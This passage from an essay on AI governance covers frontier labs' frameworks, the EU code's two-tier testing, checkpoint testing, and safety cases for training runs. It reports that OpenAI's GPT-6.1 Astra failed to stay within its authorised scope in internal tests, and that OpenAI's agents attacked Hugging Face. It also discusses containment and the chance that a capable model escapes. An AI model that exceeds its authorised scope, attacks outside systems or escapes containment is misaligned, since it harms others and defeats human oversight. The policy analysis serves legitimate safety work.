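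Later rules depend more on judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers small updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount, so OpenAI has to measure an update's capabilities to find out whether it is covered. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The processes in the new document apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight.

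The EU code addresses the measurement problem with two levels of testing. A company runs lighter, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of training or when more people get access. If the results are worrying, it looks more closely or repeats the full assessment. It must also update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. These grounds can include more training after release, or giving an unchanged model new tools or more computation for each answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

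This arrangement is only as reliable as the lightweight tests. A test of chemistry knowledge won't detect that a model has become more willing to deceive people. The code does, however, require companies to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail. This list is a useful, informal description of the update class because the regulator can use it to see which changes the original assessment was not meant to cover.

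Developers sometimes state which checkpoint they tested in a system card, the document they publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's December 2024 card for its o1 model is unusually clear that outside testers and the tests for catastrophic risks used a near-final checkpoint, not the release version. Further training between the two improved the model's ability to follow instructions and formats. OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied because the changes were incremental and the base model was the same.

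That may well have been right, but neither reason shows it. Fraser and colleagues' models also kept the same base, and ordinary instruction training still made them fulfil more unsafe requests. Quickly repeating some of the catastrophic-risk tests on the release version would have given better evidence. Still, unlike a card that gives only the model's name, OpenAI's explanation lets readers see that it applied one version's result to another and judge the argument.

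### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer pair of OpenAI models shows why a predecessor's approval isn't enough. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

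The version number suggests that GPT-6.1 is a modest update. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as its predecessor, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model, and an approval of the whole model would have covered GPT-6.1 too. OpenAI tested the new version separately and reached a different decision. Developers should test new versions separately in this way when a guarantee applies to only one set of weights.

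The failure might also be relevant to the older version. Under the EU code, a near miss involving a similar model can be a reason to update a Model Report, as can a better method of testing. If GPT-6.1 failed a test that OpenAI had never given to GPT-6, the sensible next step would be to run it on GPT-6 too. GPT-6 might pass, in which case the update probably introduced the problem. If it also failed, its original approval would be in doubt, even though the weights hadn't changed.

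### Arguing that a training run is safe

All these rules mainly cover models that people will use, but a model can cause harm before its training is finished. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with tools and a computer, and training reinforces its successful attempts. A developer therefore has to decide, before the weights exist, whether the training run that will produce them is safe to start.

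Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to make comparable decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026.

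A training run can be unsafe even if its final model is safe, and vice versa. Suppose a run starts the toy network at w = 2, takes it to 3.5 halfway through and finishes at 2.5. The final network meets its specification, but the network at w = 3.5 could have caused a crash if it had been steering an aircraft. If the run instead ends at w = 3.5 on a computer connected to nothing, it harms nobody, but the network it produces is unfit for use.

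The argument for a training run therefore has to cover every checkpoint, as well as the isolation, monitoring and security around them. Good containment can make up for some ignorance about the weights, but not all of it, because a sufficiently capable model might escape.

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes these steps to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence suggesting that Astra might reach the company's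 "Critical" level of cyber capability. The hold ended on 28 August.

Using the smaller runs to justify a larger one requires assuming that their results will hold at the larger scale. That assumption is weakest when the larger run is meant to produce abilities that the smaller ones lacked. The safeguards are easier to test because a developer can attack its own isolation and monitoring before the new model exists, though passing those tests would show only that the safeguards withstand today's attackers.

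A developer can rely less on the assumption by testing checkpoints during the run. If it stops every 1,000 steps and continues only when the latest checkpoint passes, it has to show only that 1,000 more steps from a tested checkpoint won't produce something the containment can't hold. This is a lineage claim with a small update class, which the developer can shrink further by testing more often.
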